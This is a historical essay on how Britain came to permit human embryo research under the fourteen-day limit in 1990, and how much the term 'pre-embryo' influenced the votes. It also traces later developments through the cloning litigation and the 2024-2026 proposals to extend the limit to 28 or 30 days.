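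David Alton, an opponent of research, interrupted to ask whether a developing human was a person with the full protection of the law after two weeks. Clarke said no, and added that development was continuous and the streak was only a sensible place to stop. So he did not think that a person began at day fourteen, which leaves open why the streak should matter so much. Dame Elaine Kellett-Bowman then objected that he spoke of embryos "perishing" when the Bill would allow scientists to destroy them. Clarke replied that he did not mind using the word "destruction". He kept the same argument, because it depended on what the embryo was and on what the research might achieve.

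The Bill also used the word "embryo". Members of both Houses who voted for research voted for a text that explicitly let scientists create human embryos and use them in experiments.

### The votes

Norfolk's amendment failed by 80 votes to 234. In April the government put a similar amendment to the Commons to give MPs the same choice. They rejected the ban by 364 votes to 193 (Hansard, 1990) and then approved the clause by 362 to 189.

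| Date | House | Question | For a ban | Against a ban | Share for a ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 February 1985 | Commons | Second reading of Powell's Bill | 238 | 66 | 78% |
| October 1986 | Commons | Leave to bring in Hargreaves's Bill | 229 | 129 | 64% |
| 8 February 1990 | Lords | Amendment to remove the clause allowing research | 80 | 234 | 25% |
| 23 April 1990 | Commons | Amendment to remove research from the Bill | 193 | 364 | 35% |

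Over five years, Commons votes for a ban fell by only 45, while votes against it rose by almost 300. The opponents of research lost some support, but they were outnumbered mainly because MPs who had not taken part before voted against the ban.

Mulkay (1997), in *Embryo research and the slippery slope*, wrote that the research lobby won over many undecided politicians and "a substantial number" of firm opponents. Hansard's voting lists for 1986 and 1990 support both claims. About 45 MPs who had voted for Hargreaves's Bill in 1986 voted against a ban in 1990, including Douglas Hurd, Norman Lamont and Charles Kennedy. More than a hundred voted for a ban both times. Only one MP, Michael McNair-Wilson, switched from opposing a ban to supporting one, and in the 1990 debate he asked what good embryo research had done in the past four years.

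Those 45 converts make up about a fifth of the increase in votes for research between 1986 and 1990. The rest came from MPs who had not voted in 1986 or had entered Parliament since. Some of the converts may not have been firmly opposed in 1986, because voting to let an MP introduce a Bill that can't become law is only a small commitment.

At least one peer changed his position markedly. The Earl of Halsbury, who had spoken of murder in 1984, voted with the majority against a ban.

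The lists therefore show that minds changed, but not why. Ennals, who used "pre-embryo" most freely, had supported research from the beginning, and so had Clarke, who did not use the word. To show that the word changed anyone's mind, one would need to find a member who switched sides and gave the new description of the embryo as the reason.

### Hope and fear

In *Rhetorics of Hope and Fear in the Great Embryo Debate*, Mulkay (1993) identified two ways of speaking in the final parliamentary debate, one for research and one against it. He thought the argument was about more than what to call the embryo, and linked the two ways of speaking to different ideas about who belongs to the human community, and so about where the moral limits on research should lie.

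Norfolk's phrase "unborn brothers and sisters" placed the embryo inside that community. Thurnham's 1986 speech was about people whose membership nobody questioned, such as childless couples and handicapped children. The term "pre-embryo" supported Thurnham's way of speaking, because if the embryo is not yet a member, research can help those people without harming any other member.

Speakers who feared research usually worried about its long-term consequences. Sir Trevor Skeet, a Conservative whose 1988 speech Mulkay quotes at length, asked why the limit should stay at fourteen days and not become "20, 30 or 40 days". He thought scientists might eventually grow a child entirely in the laboratory, or breed people with chosen characteristics, perhaps within two lifetimes. He believed licences would not prevent this, because the people most eager for knowledge would ignore the law. Mulkay found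 the same elements in many speeches against research: great respect for the power of science, distrust of scientists' motives, and doubt that outsiders could control them.

Supporters called such speeches wild speculation and said that Parliament should stick to what it could foresee, but they speculated too. The Labour MP Michael Meacher, who complained in 1984 about "fantasies of futuristic horror", predicted in the same speech that doctors might one day use cells from embryos to repair the heart, the brain or the liver, though he admitted that this could be far off. Both sides judged the research partly by predictions about where it would lead, which nobody could check in 1984.

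### Who mentioned Frankenstein

Robert Edwards complained in 1989 that science fiction had turned people against embryo research. He said the trouble had started with Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, and that Frankenstein loomed over every debate about biology. Mulkay tested this claim by looking for references to science fiction.

Mulkay found surprisingly few references to science fiction. In the five main debates from 1984 to 1988, opponents of embryo research mentioned it four times and supporters six times. In the later debates each side did so twice. The early difference is small, but opponents dominated those debates and so had far more opportunities to mention it. Mulkay's count for opponents is slightly low because it leaves out Norfolk, who speaks in Hansard of a "brave new world scenario" on the evening of 8 February 1990. He said this after the vote on research, where the part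 of the debate that Mulkay studied ends.

The two sides used the stories differently. In 1984 Baroness Masham used one as a warning about scientists. She recalled a film about a man made in a laboratory who escaped and did terrible things, and she asked whether embryo research might lead to a Hitler-like theory of perfect human beings. Frank Dobson, who supported research, used Frankenstein to explain why people were so afraid of scientists. He told the Commons that autumn that the monster weighed on everyone's subconscious. He thought the story was useful if it kept people on their guard but should not stop them from accepting the benefits of controlled research.

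Supporters could make this point about opponents who had never mentioned Frankenstein. A speech like Skeet's, with its powerful scientists and disaster in the distant future, already resembled a horror story, so it was easy to dismiss as one. Nobody could do the same to a speech that promised cures, because no equally famous kind of fiction shows scientists keeping their promises. Mulkay concluded that these stories probably weakened the campaign against research, though he accepted that nobody could know for certain.

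### The newspapers

The popular press referred to Frankenstein when the White Paper appeared in November 1987. *The Sun* printed a still from the film. *Today* used the headline "Clamp on Frankenstein Scientists", although its report said the government considered such experiments unlikely. *Nature* reproduced the headline with a contemptuous comment.

By the final months of the debate this kind of imagery had almost disappeared. Of the 85 press items in Mulkay's collection, more than thirty strongly opposed research, but only one used science fiction, a passage from *Brave New World* that the *Independent on Sunday* printed six days after the Commons vote. *The Sun* and *Today* now ran stories about happy mothers holding healthy IVF babies. Mulkay thinks these papers had no settled view of embryo research and printed whatever made a good story. As the research lobby became better organised,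 it supplied more of the stories and pictures, and its material came to dominate the coverage.

More than a third of the items in the coverage were strongly against research. Supporters still had an advantage, because newspapers could illustrate their stories with photographs of mothers and babies, whereas a two-day-old embryo is too small to see. On the morning of the Commons vote, every MP received in the post a plastic model of a fetus, which looked nothing like an embryo of under fourteen days. It was probably sent with the next day's votes on abortion in mind. According to Hansard, the Speaker received numerous complaints about it.

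### How the book puts the findings together

The 1997 book begins with two chapters of history, followed by chapters on the possible influences: the political parties and ministers, the research lobby, the newspapers, women and men, science and religion, and Frankenstein. The pre-embryo has no chapter of its own, though Turney's review in Times Higher Education lists the scientists' authority to define it among their advantages in the debate.

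The chapter *Political parties and ministerial tactics* explains why these influences had time to take effect. In 1984 the government agreed that a law was urgent, and opponents of research, who had a majority, wanted one immediately. Ministers then delayed for five years, saying that they were divided, that they had to stay neutral on a question of conscience, and that they should wait for Parliament to reach a consensus. Critics accused them of "making consultation a substitute for action" to frustrate the majority.

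A law passed in 1985 would almost certainly have banned embryo research. By 1990 scientists had built up a lobby, newspapers had shown readers dozens of IVF babies, and Hammersmith Hospital had announced the first pregnancies after embryo testing. The term "pre-embryo" and the tests supported each other, and Bigg argues that the lobby used both to present biology as a way to reach widely shared medical goals.

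In a circular of December 1988, Norfolk passed on a suspicion that some officials were deliberately delaying in the hope that, "given time, human embryo research will become more acceptable". He still thought his side had an enormous majority in the Commons. The circular is preserved in Hansard because Lord Houghton read it out in the Lords.

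## How much of the outcome the word explains

"Pre-embryo" probably explains only a small part of the 1990 result. It gave supporters of research a convenient way to state their case and may have reassured some undecided members, but the evidence is better for other causes, especially the promise of preventing inherited disease.

Testimony from a member who switched sides could show whether the word changed minds, but so could other evidence. A pollster could have asked half a sample about research on "embryos" and the other half about research on "pre-embryos". Other evidence could include a shift in opinion soon after the word appeared, or more permissive laws in countries that adopted it than in those that did not. The speeches and voting lists survive in full, but historians have mostly interviewed scientists and officials, and the one poll they cite was about disease.

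Ferrer Colomer and Pastor are sure that the word "pre-embryo" "and the arguments behind it" won over many MPs. They cite Mulkay for this and do not name an MP who said it. Their claim is also hard to test, because supporters often made the same arguments without the word.

The closest thing to testimony about the word's effect comes from Peter Braude, one of the Cambridge campaigners. In *Preimplantation genetic diagnosis and embryo research* (2001), he recalls that the term was useful to people "who were struggling with developmental concepts". He admits that opponents thought it a ploy and that some scientists thought it invalid or unnecessary. Braude had a stake in the outcome, and he conflates the Warnock committee, which did not use the word, with the later campaign. But he is probably right that having two names made the biology easier for a newcomer to follow. An MP who came to understand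 that most of the early cells become placenta might have changed sides, and it would be hard to tell whether the word or the fact had persuaded him.

### The promise of preventing inherited disease

To test embryos for inherited disease, doctors fertilise several eggs, remove a cell or two from each embryo after about three days, and transfer only embryos that appear free of the disorder. The couples in the first successful cases, at Hammersmith Hospital, risked passing on diseases carried on the X chromosome, which mostly affect boys. The doctors there looked for DNA found only on the Y chromosome, which marks an embryo as male, and transferred female embryos.

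Theodosiou and Johnson report that Robert Winston, who led the team, thought its announcement had "decisively altered" opinion in Parliament. The announcement was well timed, coming five days before the Commons vote. But the Lords had voted for research by almost three to one about ten weeks earlier, so the announcement cannot explain their decision. In the Commons, it may have increased a majority that already existed.

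The promise of such tests is a stronger candidate, because campaigners had been making it since early 1985. That April, a Marplan poll found that 32 per cent of people supported embryo research. When the pollsters asked about research that would help to eliminate genetic diseases, nearly half of the opponents changed their minds and support rose to 51 per cent. This was two months before newspapers and journals reported the VLA's guidelines, which used the new word "pre-embryo". The question assumed that the research would succeed, and agreeing with a pollster is easier than voting for a law. Still, the poll is rare evidence of people changing their answer when given a particular reason.

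Theodosiou and Johnson checked the February 1985 debate on Powell's Bill and found that ten of the eleven supporters of research who spoke mentioned the control of genetic disease, and ten of the thirteen opponents responded to the point. Scientists had briefed the supporters on it beforehand. These findings contradict Mulkay's view that genetic disease was a minor theme in the early debates and became central later.

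This correction makes the promise of preventing disease look both older and less powerful. Its advocates used it in almost every speech and lost by more than three to one. Supporters lost again in 1986, when "pre-embryo" had been in use for over a year. Neither the promise nor the word was enough to win a Commons vote in the 1980s, so something else must have changed by 1990, such as how credible the promise was, how many people had heard it, or which members turned up.

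The tests were also partly a result of the political fight. In an article submitted in July 1984, Anne McLaren wrote that embryo testing could "only be considered as a last resort", because it would lower IVF's already poor success rate. In March 1985, a month after the vote on Powell's Bill, she and a colleague wrote in *Nature* that the means were "just around the corner". Powell and his allies then demanded details of the research that a ban would stop. Theodosiou and Johnson argue that this pressure gave scientists a reason to develop the tests, and note that serious work began only in 1986.

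A technical advance came at the same time. At a meeting in November 1986, the geneticist Marcus Pembrey described the polymerase chain reaction, a new method of copying tiny amounts of DNA. Robert Edwards had thought that embryos could not supply geneticists with enough cells. Pembrey remembered him dancing around the room and shouting, "75 cells, 75 cells, we are going to be able to do it!" Theodosiou and Johnson argue that technical limits alone do not explain the delay, because researchers had been determining the sex of animal embryos without this method for years. Politics seems to have made the work urgent, and the new method seems to account for much of its speed.

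McLaren therefore promoted both the tests and the word within a few months of each other, in response to the same threat, so it is hard to treat them as independent causes and ask which one decided the vote.

### Would a ban have stopped the tests?

The day after the Hammersmith announcement, opponents of research put down a motion, *Human Fertilisation And Embryology Bill* (Winterton, 1990), disputing press reports that a vote against research would prevent embryo testing. Winterton argued that testing could continue because another part of the Bill let clinics obtain licences to check whether an embryo was suitable for transfer. Only nine MPs signed the motion, including Winterton.

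She had a good point about the Bill, but the Hammersmith test could only tell male embryos from female ones. Doctors who wanted to detect a particular faulty gene, and so avoid discarding healthy male embryos, still needed more research. An official had similarly warned Powell in 1985 that embryo testing would first "depend on further research" which his Bill might forbid. Sarah Franklin and Celia Roberts, in a study of embryo testing that Theodosiou and Johnson quote, thought the tests were so persuasive because they offered both an almost immediate benefit and a reason to continue the research.

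The tests also mattered to people who disliked abortion. Parliament was then considering a lower time limit for abortion, and both sides talked about late abortions after a diagnosis of serious abnormality. Embryo testing would let some couples avoid that choice. The MP Robert Rhodes James criticised the "illogicality" of colleagues who wanted a lower limit but opposed research that would make late abortions unnecessary. People who believed that an embryo has a full right to life could reject his argument, but it could appeal to members who were uneasy about abortion and had no firm view of the embryo.

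### Divisions and mistakes among the opponents

Powell approved of embryo testing. He believed doctors had a duty not to transfer an unsatisfactory embryo, and he told the committee examining his Bill that testing could continue under it. This lost him allies. David Poole, who chaired the Association of Lawyers for the Defence of the Unborn, withdrew his support because the Bill would allow clinics to discard embryos with a "genetic imperfection". A ban on research could therefore attract both people who wanted to protect every embryo and people who accepted selection, but only as long as nobody raised the issue of testing.

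Other opponents said the tests would never work. Jérôme Lejeune, a French geneticist opposed to abortion, had told MPs so, and six speakers cited him in the February 1985 debate. Eight leading geneticists disputed his claim in *The Times*. When the Hammersmith team made the tests work, opponents who had relied on Lejeune's prediction lost that argument, but the objection to destroying embryos for any purpose was unaffected.

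Sending plastic fetuses to MPs was a smaller mistake. Hansard's *Commons Chamber* (1990) records an MP's complaint that boxes of them had covered half the floor of the Members' Post Office, and that most of the staff who opened the packages were women, some of whom had recently had miscarriages. Another MP defended the public's right to lobby Parliament. The models offended people the senders needed to persuade, but they arrived only on the morning of the Commons vote, which opponents lost by 171, so they are unlikely to have affected the result.

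### Lobbying, delay and licensing

The Kirby Laing Centre (2021), a Christian research institute, says that many opponents changed their minds "probably as a result of lobbying" by scientific and medical organisations. "Probably" is fair, since nobody has a record of which briefings reached which members or what effect they had. The lobby was also broad. Charities such as Mencap, for people with learning disabilities, and Sense, for people who are deafblind, supported Progress. *Species Choice and Model Use* reports that campaigners also distributed factsheets explaining why animal research could not answer every question about human reproduction.

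Patients had an advantage over scientists, whom opponents could accuse of defending their own careers. In a lecture reported by Progress Educational Trust, Franklin said that IVF patients' experiences featured prominently in the parliamentary debates. An MP moved by a childless couple could decide without a theory of the embryo that the research should continue, but he still had to believe that it was not a grave wrong.

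The government's delay gave the lobby time to organise. Jon Turney goes further in his review for Times Higher Education, saying that scientists had the government's "tacit support". The delay mattered because scientists had more to gain from waiting than their opponents, whose case stayed much as it had been in 1984. But delay alone could not change anyone's mind, and opponents had the same five years to campaign.

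John Habgood, who as Archbishop of York had rejected the word "pre-embryo" in the Lords, discussed the causes of the outcome in a 1997 article that Ferrer Colomer and Pastor summarise. He listed the delay, the promised benefits, and the claim that opponents' fears came from ignorance and religious prejudice. He thought the delay gave the lobby time to change how people saw the embryo, and the new word made the fourteen-day proposal seem more scientific. He disliked the word, so he had little reason to exaggerate its influence.

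Licensing also reassured people who feared where the research would lead. From 1985, scientists who applied to the Voluntary Licensing Authority had to explain why they could not use another species and show that their work was relevant to a clinical problem, such as infertility or genetic disease. In 1990 Parliament only had to approve research under licence, since nobody was asking members to leave scientists unregulated.

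Franklin sees the arrangement as a social contract, in which the public let IVF and embryo research continue in return for oversight. In the lecture, Franklin said that Mary Warnock accepted that people would never agree on the right way to treat embryos and looked for what was "alright for enough people". On this view, a virtue of the fourteen-day line is that nobody has to derive it from a theory of the embryo. Franklin and Jackson (2024), in *The 14 day rule and human embryo research*, likewise attribute the rule's stability partly to how carefully the people who devised it considered social expectations.

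The licensing system's criminal penalties for keeping an embryo too long make sense if the embryo matters, at least to the public, but the word "pre-embryo" suggested to many people that it mattered less. A member who thought embryos deserved some protection could vote for the system without accepting the word, as Habgood did.

### What interviews could add

Turney admired Mulkay's book but called its "complete reliance on documentary evidence" the only serious weakness. He also thought Mulkay sometimes strayed into "sheer speculation", particularly about the new licensing authority's decisions after 1990. The first criticism matters for the question of motive, since an MP who changed sides because of a disabled relative or a conversation with a constituent might never have said so in the Commons.

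Interviews can also mislead, because people asked about a campaign decades later may describe the part they now wish they had played. When McLaren's former collaborators told Bigg that they had only conveyed the biology, they were distancing themselves from a case they had helped to build. Politicians would be no more reliable, but interviews with a few dozen of them about why they switched would still be better evidence than any now available.

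McLaren called her way of combining different kinds of argument "superimposition", which the biologist C. H. Waddington, an early influence on her, had also used as a term. Bigg regards this method as a good model for making policy, not as a trick. Because McLaren used "pre-embryo" to support her other arguments and used those arguments to support the word, it may be impossible to measure what the word contributed on its own.

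Patricia Spallone, a feminist critic of reproductive technology, was more suspicious of the word. McLaren had described to her how the VLA adopted it, and she later gave a paper called "How the Pre-embryo Got Its Spots", after Kipling's comic tale of how the leopard got his. The title treats the pre-embryo as something whose origin needs a story, rather than a stage that scientists simply found. Feminist critics also objected that the argument over the embryo's status left out the women who supplied the eggs and underwent the treatment. Calling the embryo a pre-embryo or an unborn child did nothing to correct this. But not all feminists opposed the research, and the Women's Reproductive Rights Centre joined the scientists' campaign against Powell's Bill.

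### The same word in other countries

Other countries provide a rough test of how much the word mattered. If it had a large effect of its own, countries that used it should have been more willing to permit embryo research.

| Country | The word by 1990 | National rule on embryo research by 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Used by many supporters of research, but not in the Act | Allowed under licence up to fourteen days, including on embryos made for research |
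| Spain | Written into law in 1988 | Allowed within narrow limits, with a ban on making embryos for research |
| United States | Used by the American Fertility Society from 1986 | No national law and no federal funding |
| Germany | Not in the law | Banned |

The United States had Clifford Grobstein, who introduced the argument, and a professional society that adopted the word, but it had no national decision for the word to influence. The Ethics Advisory Board proposed a fourteen-day limit in 1979, but *The Warnock Report and International Human Embryo Research Policies* (Matthews and Gallego Marquez, 2019) notes that the limit was "never codified". Federal rules required the board's approval for grants, so nobody could approve one after the board ceased to exist in 1980. Private clinics carried on with little regulation. The American case shows that the word was not enough to produce a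 settlement, but it provides little evidence of how the word would have affected a vote like the British one.

American judges did find the word useful. In 1992 the Tennessee Supreme Court had to decide what to do with a divorced couple's frozen embryos. Lejeune had testified at the trial that there was no such thing as a pre-embryo, and the trial judge had ruled that the embryos were human beings. The Supreme Court preferred the American Fertility Society's account and held that "preembryos" were neither persons nor property. The Nation's *Genes, Genius, Genies* describes a later case in Arizona, in which a couple sued a clinic that had lost or destroyed some of their embryos. The court again used "pre-embryos" as a special category, which the magazine's columnist saw as a way to dodge the political controversy. Unlike Congress, which could avoid the issue, judges had to decide the cases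 before them, and the word gave them a way to do so without ruling on when a person begins.

Spain is the better test, because its legislators did adopt the word. The Spanish law on assisted reproduction of November 1988 used *preembrión* for roughly the first fourteen days. The British Act, passed two years later, avoided the term but was less strict. The Spanish law prohibited fertilising human eggs for any purpose except procreation, and it confined most research to pre-embryos that were not viable. In 2006 Spain widened the research allowed on spare pre-embryos, and in 2007 it again banned making pre-embryos for research. The word stayed in the law while the rules changed, so it cannot have determined the rules.

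Germany and Britain both legislated in 1990, but Germany took the opposite approach. *In the democracies of DNA* (Jasanoff, 2005) explains that Germany's Constitutional Court had granted the embryo full human dignity from the moment the nuclei of egg and sperm fuse. Under the German law, doctors may create only as many embryos as they will transfer to the woman, and never more than three, so there should rarely be any of the spare embryos that the British had argued about for years. German and British embryologists knew the same facts about twinning and the primitive streak.

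Sheila Jasanoff, who studies how governments use science, thinks such differences follow from each country's political habits. In her comparison, Britain relies on expert bodies to settle unclear cases, Germany on firm legal principles, and the United States on the market, with courts settling disputes afterwards. *Regulatory diversity*, a review of her book *Designs on Nature* in Issues in Science and Technology, reports her view that the pre-embryo came from a British mixture of pragmatism, empiricism and trust in experts. If so, the word was partly a result of the conditions that made a compromise possible, and those conditions explain some of the influence that people attribute to it. Her explanation works better for the differences between countries than for the change within Britain, because the British had much the same political habits in 1985, when the Commons voted for a ban.

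## What became of the word and the limit after 1990

Parliament put the fourteen-day limit into law without using "pre-embryo", the word scientists had coined for the stage before that limit. The *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990* defines an embryo as "a live human embryo where fertilisation is complete", and treats fertilisation as complete when a two-cell zygote appears. The Act also counts eggs that are still being fertilised as embryos. In law, an embryo therefore exists from the start of fertilisation, about two weeks earlier than under the definition used by the Voluntary Licensing Authority (VLA).

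Section 3 of the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990* bars anyone from creating, keeping or using an embryo outside the body without a licence, and no licence can authorise "keeping or using an embryo after the appearance of the primitive streak". The streak "is to be taken to have appeared" by the end of fourteen days, counting the day on which egg and sperm are mixed as the first and excluding any time in a freezer. A laboratory that mixes them on 1 March must therefore stop by the end of 14 March, even if nobody has seen a streak, and must stop sooner if one appears.

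The limit is based on the appearance of the primitive streak, but the law sets it at a fixed fourteen days, much as Mary Warnock had wanted. The law uses a legal fiction that the streak has appeared slightly earlier than it usually does.

In the VLA's vocabulary, an embryo begins at the primitive streak, which is when the Act requires scientists to stop using it. If Parliament had adopted that meaning, the licensing rules would not have covered almost everything that laboratories handled unless the Act had used a second word for it. Parliament instead used "embryo" throughout, put every fertilised egg in a dish under a new regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), and still allowed research.

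### The decline of "pre-embryo"

By the end of 2000, a critic of embryo cloning had written that the term "pre-embryo" "has now been forgotten". Sexton (2000) observed in *How to talk about cloning without talking about cloning* that people now spoke of "a bundle of cells no bigger than a pinhead". Austin Smith, an Edinburgh scientist who wanted to take stem cells from human embryos, complained that the public did not understand that "we are talking about a ball of a hundred cells".

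"Forgotten" was too strong, since "pre-embryo" was still in Spanish law. Sexton was also giving an impression and hadn't counted how often scientists used the word. But she seems to have been right about British policy. In the 2026 argument over the limit, supporters and opponents of longer research both say "embryo", though some opponents say "unborn baby".

The word "pre-embryo" had probably lost its purpose, because the vote was won and anyone who wanted a licence after 1990 had to apply to use "embryos". Many scientists had never liked the word either. Michael Mulkay, in a passage that Sexton quotes, wrote that many people in science thought it hid moral and political judgements behind "an illusion of scientific objectivity".

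The next argument about names concerned cloning. After Dolly the cloned sheep was announced in 1997, British ministers condemned the cloning of people. An official consultation in 1998 separated "reproductive cloning", which is meant to produce a baby, from "therapeutic cloning", which is not, though both use the same technique. But in August 2000 the government proposed to let scientists study cloned embryos as a source of cells for treating disease. Sexton argues that the adjective "therapeutic" settled the matter in advance, since hardly anyone opposes therapy. The Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity, avoided the phrase when it studied public attitudes because it "might obscure a deeper insight into participants' attitudes".

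Some people stopped saying "cloning". The government's expert report of 2000 used "cell nuclear replacement" in its title instead. According to Sexton, scientists had tried similar phrases before and dropped them because they reminded people of nuclear energy.

Parliament had to discuss the status of the embryo again ten years after the vote that "pre-embryo" had supposedly helped to win. *The politics of cloning* (2003) applied Mulkay's method to the parliamentary debates on stem cells and found a "return to the embryo question". Speakers invoked people whose diseases stem cells might treat, and couples whose spare embryos researchers would need.

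### Cloning and the Quintavalle case

Cloning also exposed a weakness in the statutory definition. In cell nuclear replacement, a scientist replaces the nucleus of an unfertilised egg with the nucleus of a body cell. The egg may then divide like an embryo, although no sperm was involved.

Parliament tried to ban human cloning in a 1990 Act. According to the Progress Educational Trust's *Never mind the law on cloning*, the Act prohibited replacing the nucleus of an embryo's cell, but the new technique replaced the nucleus of an egg, so the ban did not cover it. The definition of "embryo" also seemed not to cover it, because nothing had been fertilised.

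The ProLife Alliance, an anti-abortion group, took the government to court over this gap. In *Regina (on the Application of Bruno Quintavalle on Behalf of Pro-Life Alliance)* (2001), the High Court agreed that a cloned embryo was not an embryo under the Act. On that reading, scientists needed no licence to make one and could keep it for as long as they liked. The Court of Appeal reversed the ruling in January 2002, and the House of Lords, then the highest court, sided with the government on 13 March 2003.

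The two sides had swapped positions since the 1980s. Opponents of embryo research now argued for a narrow legal meaning of "embryo", and the government for a wide one. The opponents presumably wanted a gap in the law because it would force Parliament to legislate again.

The judges gave several reasons for reading the definition widely:

- **The purpose of the words.** According to PET's *Interpreting the House of Lords decision on cloning*, the judges held that "where fertilisation is complete" fixed the time at which legal control began. It did not restrict how an embryo could be made.
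- **Ordinary meaning.** The definition of "embryo" contains the word "embryo", so whoever drafted it must have taken the normal meaning for granted, and that meaning includes a cloned embryo.
- **Changing circumstances.** In *Regina v Secretary of State for Health ex parte Quintavalle* (2003), Lord Steyn said that courts should generally treat an Act as "always speaking", which lets them apply it to present conditions.
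- **What Parliament knew.** Lord Bingham held that Parliament could not have meant to exclude embryos made without fertilisation, because it did not know they were possible.

PET's *Shoddy judgement from law lords*, by an opponent of the ruling, calls Bingham's statement "complete rubbish" and complains that the Act would now cover embryos made in any way. Parliament knew about cloning in 1990, since it tried to ban it. But the method it banned started with an embryo, so Bingham may still have been right that Parliament had not foreseen the method at issue in the ruling. The better criticism is that the judges left the words about fertilisation with very little effect.

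In 2008 Parliament deleted them. The amended *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990* defines an embryo as "a live human embryo", and the fourteen days now run from the day the process of creating the embryo began. Parliament also created a separate category, the "human admixed embryo", for embryos that combine human and animal material, and applied the same limit to them.

The new definition is circular, but Julian Hitchcock, who sat on the working group for Britain's code of practice on embryo models, defends it in an article for PET. He notes that Samuel Johnson's dictionary defined a cow as the female of a bull, which works well enough for readers who already know what a bull is. He thinks that in 1990 Parliament wrote into law the hypothesis that all embryos come from fertilisation, and that cloning refuted it. He would rather let evidence determine what an embryo is.

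Hitchcock's other example comes from European patent law. In 2011 the European Court of Justice defined a human embryo by its capacity to begin developing into a human being. The Court's definition included parthenotes, which are unfertilised eggs that scientists have stimulated to divide. This definition by potential went wrong, as Parliament's definition by origin had, and the Court later had to accept that parthenotes cannot become human beings and so are not embryos.

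A circular definition avoids such mistakes, but it helps only when people already agree on what an embryo is. They more or less agreed about cloned embryos, which Lord Millett described as indistinguishable from any others except in how they were made.

### The experiments of 2016

Greely (2022), in *The 14-Day Embryo Rule*, calls the limit "truly academic" for most of its history. That changed in 2016, when two teams, one in Britain and one in the United States, kept human embryos alive for twelve or thirteen days. The embryos attached to the culture dish and kept organising their tissues without contact with a mother's cells.

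Both teams stopped by day fourteen or when the primitive streak formed. British law required the British scientists to stop. Matthews and colleagues explain that the Americans were respecting an international norm, since privately funded researchers in the United States may legally go further. In 2021 Matthews and colleagues wrote that scientists everywhere still appeared to observe the limit, whatever their country's law required.

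Later work made it more likely that embryos could survive past day fourteen. *Are we ready for the revision of the 14-day rule?* describes a three-dimensional culture system for human embryos, first reported in 2020, and claims that monkey embryos had developed in the laboratory for up to twenty days. The limit was now preventing experiments that scientists had good reason to think were feasible.

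The limit may also discourage legal work. Sarah Norcross, the director of PET, says that researchers avoid projects that approach fourteen days because permission and funding are harder to get. She was arguing for an extension, but the effect is plausible, since an embryologist interested in day sixteen has less reason to build a laboratory that must stop at day fourteen.

The experiments gave supporters of research something to lose by keeping the limit, but they did not remove the Warnock committee's reason for it, which had never depended on how long embryos could survive in a dish. Magdalena Zernicka-Goetz, who led the British team, and Warnock both thought the limit should stay until there had been a more rigorous debate.

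### The case for 28 days

In 2018, Appleby and Bredenoord argued for extending the limit to 28 days. They call the period between days fourteen and 28 the "black box" of human development because embryologists know so little about it. In those two weeks the first tissues form, and the nervous system and organs start to develop. Appleby and Bredenoord expect research on this period to help explain miscarriages and some birth defects, and to help doctors predict which IVF embryos will lead to a pregnancy. Scientists could also use older embryos to check findings from organoids, miniature pieces of organ tissue grown from stem cells.

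They chose 28 days because an embryo of that age has no functional neural connections or sensory systems, and so cannot feel pain. This is a good reason to think that research on day 28 would not hurt the embryo, but it justifies stopping there only if such connections form soon afterwards. Greely arrives at a similar limit by arguing that laboratory embryos are most needed in the first four or five weeks, when researchers can rarely obtain embryos from miscarriages or abortions.

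| Limit | Who proposes it | Main reason for the number |
|---|---|---|
| 28 days | Appleby and Bredenoord | The embryo has no functional neural connections or sensory systems |
| 30 days | Nuffield Council on Bioethics (2026) | Scientists could study the closing of the neural tube and the first organs |
| Four or five weeks | Greely | After that, embryos from miscarriages and abortions are easier to obtain |

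None of these reasons concerns twins or the embryo proper. By Anne McLaren's definition, what exists after the primitive streak appears is an embryo. A scientist who wants to study embryos at day twenty cannot say that the embryo has not yet appeared or that it might still split into twins. Anyone who accepted research in the 1980s only because a pre-embryo was not yet an individual needs a new argument about benefits, pain, or how slowly moral status grows to accept research past day fourteen.

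Some opponents accept the present limit but object to moving it. Matthews and colleagues report the argument that scientists agreed to the limit as a compromise, and that dropping it as soon as it begins to restrict them would suggest they cannot be trusted to keep such agreements. Scientists also still have plenty to learn about the first fourteen days, because laboratories have been able to study the second week properly only since 2016.

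Others see a slippery slope. In 1988 Sir Trevor Skeet warned the Commons that the limit might not stay at fourteen days, and official bodies have now recommended limits of 28 and 30 days. This does not mean that scientists will end up growing children in laboratories, but critics can no longer be told that nobody wants to go further. Appleby and Bredenoord treat such fears as a sign that people have lost confidence in how governments make rules for science, and recommend an open consultation.

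Anna Smajdor, an ethicist at the University of Oslo, distrusts the promised benefits of extending the limit. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body*, she recalls that scientists once said embryonic stem cells would cure all kinds of diseases, and argues that those claims now look exaggerated. She adds that the people making the new promises would gain most directly from an extension. She also wonders whether the fourteen-day rule was ever a moral constraint, or only "a pragmatic symbol of what the public would accept".

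Scientists have a better record of keeping their promises than Smajdor allows, since they did deliver the embryo tests they had promised in the 1980s. But nobody can yet say how much research between days fourteen and thirty would yield, so supporters have to rely on what they hope to find. Norah Fogarty, a researcher at King's College London who supports the extension, says that whether to change the rule is "an ethical question for society, not a scientific one", and on this she and Smajdor agree.

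### Where the law stands in December 2026

The limit is still fourteen days. In late 2024 the HFEA recommended extending it to 28 days (PET, *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*). Peter Thompson, the HFEA's chief executive, said that research past day fourteen was becoming possible and could provide valuable information. The HFEA acknowledged that some people oppose all embryo research and that others want more work on the first fourteen days before any change, but it decided that on balance there was a case for extending the limit.

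Only Parliament can extend the limit to 28 days. Replacing "14" with "28" in the Act would not be enough, because the Act prohibits keeping an embryo after the primitive streak appears, and the law presumes that this has happened by fourteen days at the latest. Parliament would have to remove the streak from the limit, and with it the biological reason the Warnock committee gave for it.

The government has not offered to extend the limit. When a peer asked about the HFEA's recommendation, the health minister Baroness Merron answered on 10 July 2025 that her department had "no current plans" for an extension, according to Parallel Parliament's *Human Embryo Experiments* (2025).

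On 8 December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent body that advises on ethical questions in medicine and biology, recommended a maximum of thirty days. Researchers who wanted to go past day fourteen would have to justify a specific time limit for their project, and the HFEA would make that limit an enforceable condition of the licence. The two days beyond day 28 matter because the neural tube finishes closing at about that point, and studying how it closes is one of the Council's main aims.

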